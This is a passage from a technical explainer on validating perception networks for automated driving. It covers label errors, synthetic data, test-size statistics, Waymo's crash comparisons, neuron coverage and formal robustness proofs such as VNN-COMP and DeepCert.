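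Missing labels also distort tests. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians but has labels for only 900. A network that finds 855 of the 900 and none of the other 100 has a measured miss rate of 5 per cent but a true miss rate of 14.5 per cent. If it found the other 100, the test would count them as false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues report that detectors' scores depend strongly on label quality, but their ranking stays largely the same. Uncorrected labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between detectors, but not for estimating a miss rate.

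Correcting the labels is difficult. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that automatic detection missed up to 66 per cent of the errors, and that careless correction can add more errors than it removes. Penquitt and colleagues found that detection methods that work well on artificially inserted errors perform poorly on real ones. Their labels still omitted 11.6 per cent of the visible objects in a sample of KITTI images, compared with 41.5 per cent for the original labels.

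### Automatic labelling

Many companies use large networks to produce labels at lower cost. These networks run in a data centre, so they don't have to be fast enough to run in a car. They can also use later parts of a recording to label earlier ones. A figure that is unclear at 60 metres may be easy to recognise at 15, and a tracking program can then apply the label to the earlier frames.

Human labelling errors are partly random, whereas a labelling network tends to repeat its mistakes. It may, for example, label scooter riders as pedestrians throughout the dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that human review is slow because the errors are hard to predict. They therefore add an automatic check that combines a model for outlining objects with one that compares images and text. This check is useful only where its models make different mistakes from the labelling network.

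Human reviewers are not fully independent either. Penquitt and colleagues showed labellers the same objects with and without a proposed class. In some datasets, labellers chose the proposed class more often when they saw it, although this effect was weak or absent in KITTI. Reviewers who only check existing boxes will also overlook missing boxes, which were the most common error in the count of all objects.

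### Synthetic and augmented images

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to record, such as a child running in front of a car. Developers can augment existing images, for example by changing their brightness, or build new scenes in a simulator such as CARLA. A simulator supplies exact labels because its program places every object. Generative models trained on driving video can change the weather in a recording or produce new scenes. Their images may look more realistic than a simulator's, but an object may not appear exactly where the instructions specify, so the labels need checking.

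The German research project KI Absicherung aimed to make the safety of AI functions in automated driving provable, using pedestrian detection as its test case. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes the project's work as a loop that includes data generation, training, testing and the safety argument. Her overview of methods includes counterexample generation, in which a program searches for scenes that the network gets wrong so that developers can add them to the training data. The paper gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how well synthetic data worked.

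The most direct way to measure the gap between synthetic and real images is to train the same network on each kind and test both versions on real images. If the miss rate is 20 per cent after synthetic training and 8 per cent after real training, the gap is 12 percentage points. Synthetic images can be useful even when the gap is large, for example if adding them to the real images lowers the miss rate from 8 to 6 per cent.

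A cheaper method compares the statistics of the images. The Fréchet inception distance compares the averages and the spread of the two sets' embeddings. For embeddings consisting of a single number, it would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation of each set. A small distance means that the sets are similar overall, but it can hide a defect in a few important images.

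Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested how well a different similarity measure predicts a detector's performance, using only real images. They compared the shape, colour and texture of objects in the training sets with those in CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. The correlation between similarity and the detector's performance on CODA averaged 0.85 for training sets from BDD100K but only 0.27 for those from KITTI, so a similarity score cannot replace a test on real images.

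As Abrecht and colleagues point out, a more basic limit is that nobody can specify an operational design domain down to every colour and texture, so the data must also contain details that nobody specified. They suggest recording varied situations in the real world rather than relying on test tracks or synthetic data. A simulator contains only the coats, puddles and other details that somebody has modelled. Generative models learn such details from recordings, but they probably also reproduce the gaps in those recordings.

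### Errors the cycle does not find

A data engine can repeatedly miss the same error, for example with electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets. If the network classifies a scooter rider as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.97, the entropy is only 0.19, so the frame does not count as uncertain. Other networks trained on the same data probably output the same class. The driver sees the scooter and passes it normally, so the braking trigger does not save the scene. If the recording reaches the developers anyway, the labelling network may also label the rider a pedestrian, which would reinforce the error in the next round of training.

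A larger fleet does not solve this problem if every car has the same triggers. Developers can also save a small random sample of clips and have people label it without automatic proposals. If scooters appear in one clip in 100, a random sample of 500 clips has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one. If they appear in one clip in 10,000, the chance is 5 per cent. To find these rare cases, developers need information from outside the cycle, such as accident reports or news that a city has just permitted a new kind of vehicle.

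## What tests of a trained network can show

Each round of the data engine produces a new network, and someone has to decide whether it is good enough to install. A test with more independent examples can support a claim of a lower miss rate, but a test usually contains far fewer independent examples than images.

### How many tests without a miss

Suppose a network misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of all the others. The probability that it gets through n pedestrians without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this probability is small, a perfect result is unlikely to be luck. For the usual 95 per cent confidence, testers set it to 5 per cent:

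(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −3.0 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. A network with a true miss rate of p or higher therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

As an example of a proper data requirement, Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm specify a real-world test set of at least 2,200 frames. If a network misses nothing in 2,200 independent frames, the result supports a miss rate below 3 ÷ 2,200, or about 0.14 per cent. Supporting a claim of one miss in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. The 2,200 figure is only an illustration, but engineers who write such a requirement should also state the error rate from which they derived the number of frames.

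Most networks miss something in a long test. The test then has to be longer to support the same claim:

| Misses in the test | Tests needed | For a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ p | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ p | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ p | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ p | 105,000 |

Testers have to choose a row in advance. If they extend the test after each miss until the results satisfy one of the rows, their confidence is lower than 95 per cent. The shortest test also rejects many good networks. A network that misses only 1 pedestrian in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss.

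The formula applies separately to each condition that a claim covers. If 1 per cent of the 2,200 frames show pedestrians at night, a perfect result on those 22 frames supports only the claim that the miss rate at night is below about 13 per cent.

### Frames of the same object

A camera that takes ten frames a second records 2,200 frames in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. In the stop-sign example from the section on data requirements, the camera takes 58 frames of each sign, so 2,200 frames might show only 38 signs. If the network detects each sign either in all its frames or in none, the test consists of 38 trials, and a perfect result supports the claim that the miss rate is below about 8 per cent.

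Survey statisticians use a formula for the cases in between:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same sign. With m = 58 and ρ = 0.5, the 2,200 frames are equivalent to about 75 independent tests, enough to support the claim that the miss rate is below 4 per cent.

Assuming that misses are independent causes a much larger error when engineers use the miss rate per frame to estimate the miss rate per sign. Suppose the network misses a sign in 5 per cent of frames, and the car needs only one detection in ten frames. If the misses were independent, the network would miss the sign in all ten frames with a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or for about one sign in 10¹³. Now suppose the network can never read one sign in a thousand, perhaps because of faded paint or a sticker. The car then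 misses at least one sign in 1,000, which is ten billion times as many.

A network that misses signs in 5% of frames may miss one sign in 1,000 in every frame. The miss rate per frame hardly reveals such signs, because they contribute only 0.1 of the 5 percentage points. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, testers need to show that the network detects each of about 3,000 different signs in at least one frame.

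Test results for different signs and pedestrians are not always independent, because a smear on the lens or an hour of low sun can affect the detection of every object on a drive. A cautious tester therefore also compares whole drives, and treats 500 pedestrians from one rainy evening as weaker evidence than 500 from 50 evenings.

### What spoils a test set

The calculations above assume that the test images are new to the network and resemble those it will receive on the road. Leakage violates the first assumption by giving the network information about the test during training that it would not have in operation. If a developer takes every tenth frame of a video for testing, the training set contains the frame recorded a tenth of a second earlier, so the network can do well on the test by memorizing the scene.

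Separating whole drives prevents this leak, but two drives may pass the same houses, as in the road-map datasets described earlier. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the researchers who redivided those datasets by location also re-examined earlier comparisons between network designs, and found that conclusions from the original division may be misleading. Leakage can therefore lead engineers to choose the wrong design and to overestimate the one they choose.

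Some leaks are easy to find automatically. A program can calculate a perceptual hash for each image, which is a short code that stays similar when the image changes slightly. It can then look for test images whose codes nearly match those of training images. Researchers tried this on two driving datasets, KITTI and Cirrus. This finds near-duplicates, but it would probably miss the same junction photographed from the opposite direction in the rain.

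A test set also loses value through repeated use. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each with a true miss rate exactly at the permitted limit, and gives each one the failure-free test. Each network has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Networks tested on the same images tend to miss the same people, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

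Developers can avoid this by using one test set to choose between networks and restricting access to another, which they use only for the release decision. They should record how often anyone uses the second set, because seeing its results can influence the next design. If a network fails the release test, the next candidate needs to be tested on new recordings.

The third problem is that the mix of situations in the test set may differ from that on the road. Suppose a network misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at night. If 5 per cent of the test pedestrians appear at night, its measured miss rate is 1.45 per cent. A robotaxi that meets 30 per cent of its pedestrians at night would miss 3.7 per cent overall. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the result for each condition by its share in operation, if they know these shares and have tested enough night pedestrians,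 but they cannot correct for a condition that is absent from the test set.

### Which misses matter

Average precision counts a pedestrian in front of the bumper and a parked car on the far side of the road as one object each. It also summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, although the vehicle's software uses a particular one. It does not distinguish misses scattered over many objects from consecutive misses of the same person.

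The simplest improvement is to report the miss rate separately by distance, for example for pedestrians within 30 metres. A more refined measure gives each object a weight:

weighted miss rate = (sum of the weights of the missed objects) ÷ (sum of the weights of all objects)

The weight given to a missed object can depend on time to collision, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a stationary person 30 metres ahead is 2.2 seconds away and a stationary car 80 metres ahead is 5.8 seconds away. If the weight is one divided by this time, missing the person counts 2.7 times as much as missing the car.

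However, detection does not always matter most for the nearest object. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If a pedestrian first appears 12 metres ahead, even perfect perception only reduces the impact speed to about 40 km/h. If she is visible from 40 metres, the network has 1.4 seconds, or about 14 frames, to detect her before the car reaches the last point from which it can stop in time. A useful measure is therefore the share of encounters in which the network has not reliably detected the pedestrian by that point. This measure counts encounters instead of frames, so it also fits the test-size formula.

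Time to collision also understates the risk to people who might change course. A child standing on the pavement is not on a collision course, so her time to collision is infinite and her weight is zero, but she may run into the road a second later. The weights therefore have to account for where people could go as well as where they are heading.

Engineers can also measure how detection errors affect the driving path. They run the planner twice on the same scene, once with the network's detections and once with the correct labels. A missed person counts as an error if the first path comes too close to that person, and a false detection counts if it makes the car brake needlessly. This measure ignores harmless errors, but the score applies only to the planner tested. If the manufacturer changes the planner, an error that used to be harmless may cause a collision.

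In *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, Fränzle proposes addressing the same gap between single data points and the safety of the whole driving function by combining statistical guarantees for the network with the system's architecture and the constraints of the physical world. For instance, a pedestrian cannot vanish from one frame to the next, so tracking software can keep her position for a moment when the network misses her. This helps with isolated misses but not with a person the network never detects.

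### How many miles a vehicle would need

The same statistics apply to whole vehicles. Koopman and Wagner imagine a fleet of a million cars, each driven for one hour a day, with at most one catastrophic failure in 1,000 days, or one in 10⁹ hours. By the 3 ÷ p rule, a test would need three billion hours without such a failure. A hundred test cars driving day and night would take about 3,400 years.

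*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven almost RAND's distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American urban areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the fleet drove 50 million of them in the last three months. At this pace, it would cover RAND's distance in less than a year and a half.

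This does not complete the RAND test, because there has been at least one death. *Data*, an article on tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another car. Waymo's car apparently did little to cause this death, but the RAND calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. As Clubic notes, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

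A more basic objection is that the crash figures come too late. A manufacturer needs evidence before it puts a fleet on the road, and these miles were driven over years in which the software changed. Waymo describes the figures as retrospective and bases the decision to release its system on a separate safety case.

### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they allow firmer conclusions from the same distance. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

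| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where the company would have expected 58 from human drivers. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles support a rate below 0.03 per million miles, and even that limit is only about a seventh of the human rate. There were 7 pedestrian injury crashes against an expected 93. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85 per cent fewer injury crashes in an earlier comparison covering 7.14 million miles, so the advantage has remained similar while the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

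Waymo estimates the figure for human drivers from police reports. It excludes motorways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and corrects for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independent researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had to send to the federal road safety agency between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of the 736 crashes, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver. The Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

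Both analyses find a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but their human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues arrive at 1.27, using the whole urban area, including Oakland, and making no correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent lower than the first benchmark but would be only 47 per cent lower than the second. The second comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report even minor crashes, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the benchmark.

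Independent data are limited for pedestrians and cyclists, the people perception most needs to detect. Teoh and colleagues counted one qualifying crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. They estimated Waymo's crash rate with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could have been much better or much worse than human drivers. Waymo later counted 9 injury crashes involving cyclists in a larger dataset, where 65 were expected. This clearly points to an improvement, but nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the analysis. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* warns against treating the older IIHS study as a check on the new percentages.

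In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. Other critics in the article argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Teoh and colleagues add that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. They also point out that having fewer crashes than human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, does not by itself make a vehicle safe.

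Such a comparison is impossible for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

I think these results are good evidence that Waymo's whole system injures fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where it operates.

Crash statistics reveal much less about an automated vehicle's perception than about its overall safety. If a camera network misses a pedestrian but the lidar detects her, no crash occurs and the statistics don't record the error. Cautious planning and low speeds can hide errors in the same way. Also, many crashes have nothing to do with perception. The automated car was the striking vehicle in only 14 per cent of the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined across all companies.

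Driving conditions also affect the comparison. According to Auto.cz, Waymo acknowledges that it hardly ever snows where its cars drive and that its comparison does not account for the time of day. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27 per cent for human drivers. Perception could be weaker at night, or robotaxis may do more of their driving then, but nobody can tell which without mileage by time of day. To find out how well the network detects objects at night, a developer has to compare its detections with labelled recordings.

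### Simulated and staged scenarios

Scenario tests create dangerous situations on purpose, in a simulator or on a closed track. The car's actions also affect what happens next in these tests, whereas a recording shows the same next frame whatever the software decides.

The saving can be large. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 kilometres, and the manufacturer wants to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 per cent of these cases. This takes 300 encounters without a failure. On public roads the car would have to drive about three million kilometres to meet that many, while a simulator can run them in a short time. Engineers can then combine the scenarios:

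failures per kilometre = f₁ × p₁ + f₂ × p₂ + …

where fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per kilometre and pᵢ is the probability of failure in it. The frequencies still have to come from real traffic, and a scenario that nobody has listed contributes nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is.

A scenario can also be a bad test. Li, Sifakis and colleagues distinguish false rejection from false acceptance in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). False rejection occurs when passing is physically impossible, such as when a car travelling at 50 km/h must stop for a pedestrian who appears 12 metres ahead. False acceptance occurs when almost any behaviour would pass. In their example, a car approaches a green light at a speed that lets it drive straight through, so careful and reckless driving would both pass.

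In tests of eight openly available autopilots, most sometimes failed an easier version of a test they had passed. Most scenario testing assumes this won't happen. An autopilot might stop for a pedestrian at 25 metres but hit one at 30 because it chose a different manoeuvre. Testers therefore can't rely on the hardest cases to cover the easier ones, and they need many more tests in between. Commercial systems may be more consistent than these open autopilots, but a manufacturer would have to demonstrate this.

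For learned perception, the simulator's images are the main difficulty. Rain, glare and dirt affect cameras and lidars, and a simulator that omits these effects gives the network an easier task. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) collects the experiences of a three-year project that ran the same tests with a Volvo XC90 on a track and in simulators. One of the 17 challenges participants named was that accurate sensor models would have to come from the suppliers, who are reluctant to reveal their products' limitations.

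Comparing simulated and track data was difficult because sensors failed, logs contained unexplained distortions, and the two sets of data had different time steps. Track time was scarce, so the teams could repeat each scenario only a few times, and one participant said this made it hard to draw statistically significant conclusions. These are the views of a small group from one project, but several of the companies involved specialise in simulation or run test tracks.

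Engineers can check a simulator for perception by comparing the network's output in simulation with its output on a test track. Suppose the network first detects a pedestrian dummy at an average of 42 metres in ten track runs, with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and at 55 metres in the simulator. The track average is uncertain by only about 1.3 metres (4 ÷ √10), so the simulator is clearly too easy. Comparing only whether the car stopped in time would have hidden this difference, because 42 metres is enough to stop from 50 km/h. Even if the results matched closely on a dry track, they would provide little evidence that the simulator reproduces rain accurately.

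United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving call for manufacturers to provide evidence that their simulation tools are credible, as Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad note. Running more simulations cannot replace this evidence. A million runs without a failure suggest that the failure rate in the simulator is below 3 in a million. But if one real encounter in 1,000 involves something the simulator does not model, such as a reflection on wet asphalt, the runs provide no evidence about how the network handles it. A failure in simulation is often more useful than a pass, because engineers can rebuild the scene on a track and test whether the real car fails too.

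## Coverage measures and mathematical proofs for neural networks

Tests on labelled images use only a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers have also tried to find substitutes for the evidence that engineers normally get from code. Coverage measures show how much of the network the tests have exercised. Formal verification calculates limits on the network's output for a whole set of inputs, and can prove that no input in that set causes a particular error.

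### Neuron coverage

A neuron is one of the small computing units in a network's layers. In many networks, it passes on the weighted sum of its inputs if this is positive and zero otherwise, a step called a ReLU. A test covers a neuron if it drives the neuron's output above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = (neurons covered by at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

If a set of images activates 900 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 90 per cent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares the measure to statement coverage in code.

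*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage and a program that searches for test images. The program alters an image step by step until several networks trained for the same task disagree and inactive neurons become active. It needs no labels, because if two networks detect a pedestrian and a third does not, at least one of them is wrong. Its images achieved 34.4 per cent higher coverage on average than the same number of random ones, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3 per cent. However, the search for disagreement alone could have produced the accuracy gain.

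In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for higher neuron coverage to existing programs that generate misleading images. Higher coverage led to fewer detected errors and less natural images. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites their doubt that raising coverage is a meaningful goal when generating tests.

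Running an untested line of code may reveal an obvious mistake, but activating every neuron in a network can leave its errors undetected, because they usually come from combinations of many neurons' values. For example, a pedestrian at dusk may activate the same neurons as one at noon, but too weakly to be detected. Coverage also rises too fast to be informative. If a neuron is active in one image in ten, the probability that none of 100 independent images activates it is only 0.003 per cent. Yet 100 images without a missed detection support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 3 per cent.

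Later measures use neurons' output values in more detail. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Surprise coverage compares the neurons' outputs on the tests with their outputs on the training data. Neural coverage (NLC), presented in 2023, is based on how much the outputs vary and how they vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example it is 100 or 62.5, and in experiments the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it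 to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues mention a more promising measure, input domain coverage, which correlates strongly with fault detection. It converts each image into a few learned features and records which combinations of them appear in the tests. This is closer to checking whether a dataset includes rain and darkness than to measuring code coverage.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to people, calculated to make a network err. The calculation resembles training, except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it.

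Many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose a neuron receives all of them, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes each number by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the neuron's sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255 = 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, the sum typically shifts by only about 0.015. Adding random noise to test images would therefore almost never reveal the problem.

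A robustness property rules out all such changes up to a certain size. For a given image x₀ of class c, it requires that

for every image x: if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every other class k

where f_k(x) is the network's score for class k. Like the invariants that Salay and Czarnecki proposed, this is a partial specification.

### Calculating the bounds

The simplest proof method is interval propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons that reports a pedestrian if y is positive:

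h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, y = 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6. The table shows the intervals when each input can change by up to ε.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| y | 0.1 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 1.6 |

For ε = 0.1, y is always positive, so no permitted change can make the network miss the pedestrian. For ε = 0.2, the calculation does not prove this, although it is still true. Both neurons stay positive, so y equals (2x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁, which is at least 0.4. The calculated interval for y is too wide because its lower bound combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which never occur together.

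Better tools carry formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the layers instead of bare intervals. This is harder when a neuron's sum z can be either positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 1, the tool can bound max(0, z) between 0 and (z + 1)/2. It can also split the problem into two cases, one with z positive and one with z negative. Fifty such neurons could create 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion, so the tools try to settle large groups of cases at once. They end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

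### What current tools can prove

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied considerably between groups of problems:

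| Network | What may change | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 300 neurons | Five flight values | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million weights | Between one pixel and all pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector | Pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Classifiers of indoor objects for robots | Camera position or angle | 100 | 93 | 6 |
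| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | Pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The YOLO problems are the most relevant to missed pedestrians. Each proof shows that, under every permitted change, the detector still outputs at least one box for the same object with sufficient confidence. However, the detector is a much smaller version of YOLO that processes images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights are almost all +1 or −1 to save computing power. The best of them recognised 96 per cent of German signs in an ordinary test, so its test score gave little indication of this weakness. The tools had more success with the much larger VGG16, so the number of weights is not the only obstacle. The size of the permitted change to the input and the way developers trained the network also matter.

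The overall share of 94 per cent is weak evidence about road images. Almost a third of the problems involve classifying sentences, and for several groups of image problems the organisers or proposers had removed the easiest cases beforehand.

Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. In one group of networks for small everyday photographs, a network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5 per cent of the unaltered images correctly, and the tool proved robustness for 66.0 per cent of all images. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

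The tools can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 problems with small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. These problems are a poor test of such claims because their proposers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that another program can check. Until then, a manufacturer should at least run two independent tools.

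### Haze instead of pixels

Fog changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, so a property about tiny pixel changes does not cover it. Simply choosing a larger ε does not help either, because the set would then include countless images that no camera could produce. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, instead describe haze with a single unknown:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

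At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it shows only the haze colour. DeepCert searches for the lowest haze level at which a network makes an error. It can test individual levels, which is fast, or prove that the network makes no error at any level up to a limit.

A classifier can be more robust than another to pixel changes but less robust to haze. On one speed-limit sign, a small classifier tolerated pixel changes of up to 0.002 and haze of up to 0.62. A second tolerated pixel changes of up to 0.006 but haze of only up to 0.53. An engineer who chose between them by the usual pixel measure would have picked the second, even though it was less robust to haze on this sign.

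Hawkins uses DeepCert for the traffic-sign network described earlier. The selected model kept the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. He does not say whether this result comes from tests or a proof, but tests are more likely. Paterson and colleagues' proofs covered only 30 images and two small classifiers, which had accuracies of 82 and 85 per cent. They assessed their more accurate convolutional networks only by testing.

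A haze level of 0.5 also has to be related to real weather. In real fog, the share of a sign's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance. If half of it arrives from 80 metres, the distance in Hawkins's first safety requirement, then 5 per cent arrives from about 350 metres, which is roughly the visibility a weather station would report. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the haze level at 80 metres would be about 0.9. The result therefore supports driving in light fog at most, and only if the formula resembles real fog closely enough.

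### Steering between test cases

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, started with a fog formula too, but abandoned it. It reproduced the look of their simulator's fog fairly well, yet their networks reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulated fog. They therefore used pairs of simulated images from the same camera position:

image(s) = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image), for s from 0 to 1

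The experiments used four end-to-end steering networks trained in the CARLA simulator, two for a highway and two for an urban main road. In each pair, one network was trained only on clear conditions and the other also on fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, and the car drove at a constant 20 mph.

The researchers divided the range of s into 16 parts and calculated bounds on the steering for each. The car had 67 centimetres of room on either side, and a constant steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use that up in 1.85 seconds. A network passed if no combination of strengths along the route could shift its average steering by more than that angle.

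On the highway, the proofs agreed with simulated drives in all six cases with fog, night or low sun. The researchers had derived the 1.85 seconds from drives on the same highway, which weakens this evidence, although moderately different values would have given the same results. On the urban road, the proofs and drives agreed in four of six cases. In the other two, the network trained on all conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed the calculation. These failures occurred only when the strength of the fog or darkness could vary from place to place, which no simulated drive had included.

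Some errors were largest at intermediate strengths. For the urban network trained in clear conditions, low sun at full strength shifted the average steering by 0.37 times the permitted amount, but at s = 0.60 the shift was 1.87 times that amount. The network would have passed a calculation for full strength alone, yet it left its lane on every drive. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failure to the intermediate strengths, but this is doubtful because the drives used low sun at full strength.

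Averaging over the route is another possible explanation. The urban route has 133 calculation points, about 14 metres apart. If the steering error were five times the limit at ten neighbouring points and zero elsewhere, the average would be 0.38 times the limit. The network would pass, although the car could leave its lane on that stretch. The researchers' method therefore proves a bound on the average steering error, but does not prove that the car stays in its lane. They chose the average because a limit on the error for the worst single image had rejected networks that drove well.

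Ten strengths at each of the 133 points give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving. For an average over the points, however, a program can find the worst combination by checking each point separately, which takes 1,330 calculations. The proof's main advantage is that it also covers every strength between those ten.

### What such proofs can exclude

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover inputs close to chosen images, or a modelled disturbance, not "all pedestrians". A proof for one photograph of a pedestrian does not extend to another person in a different coat. The range covered can be very small. For the robot classifiers in VNN-COMP, it can be, for example, a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot moving at one metre per second covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

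A robust answer can also be wrong. If a scooter rider is mislabelled as a pedestrian, a tool may prove that the network answers "pedestrian" whatever the noise. In Paterson and colleagues' study, haze seemed to have almost no effect on how well the networks recognised one class of speed-limit sign, but only because they assigned a blank image to that class.

Defenders of formal verification can reply that a proof excludes specific types of failure. If a proof covers all haze levels up to 0.5 for an image, the network cannot pass at 0.2 and 0.4 but fail at 0.3. Tests cannot rule this out, and the open autopilots in the previous section sometimes failed easier versions of tests they had passed. Proofs can also strengthen a statistical test. If a tool proves that a network is robust for each of 3,000 independently chosen images, the 3 ÷ p rule supports the claim that it is robust for at least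 99.9 per cent of images from the same conditions.

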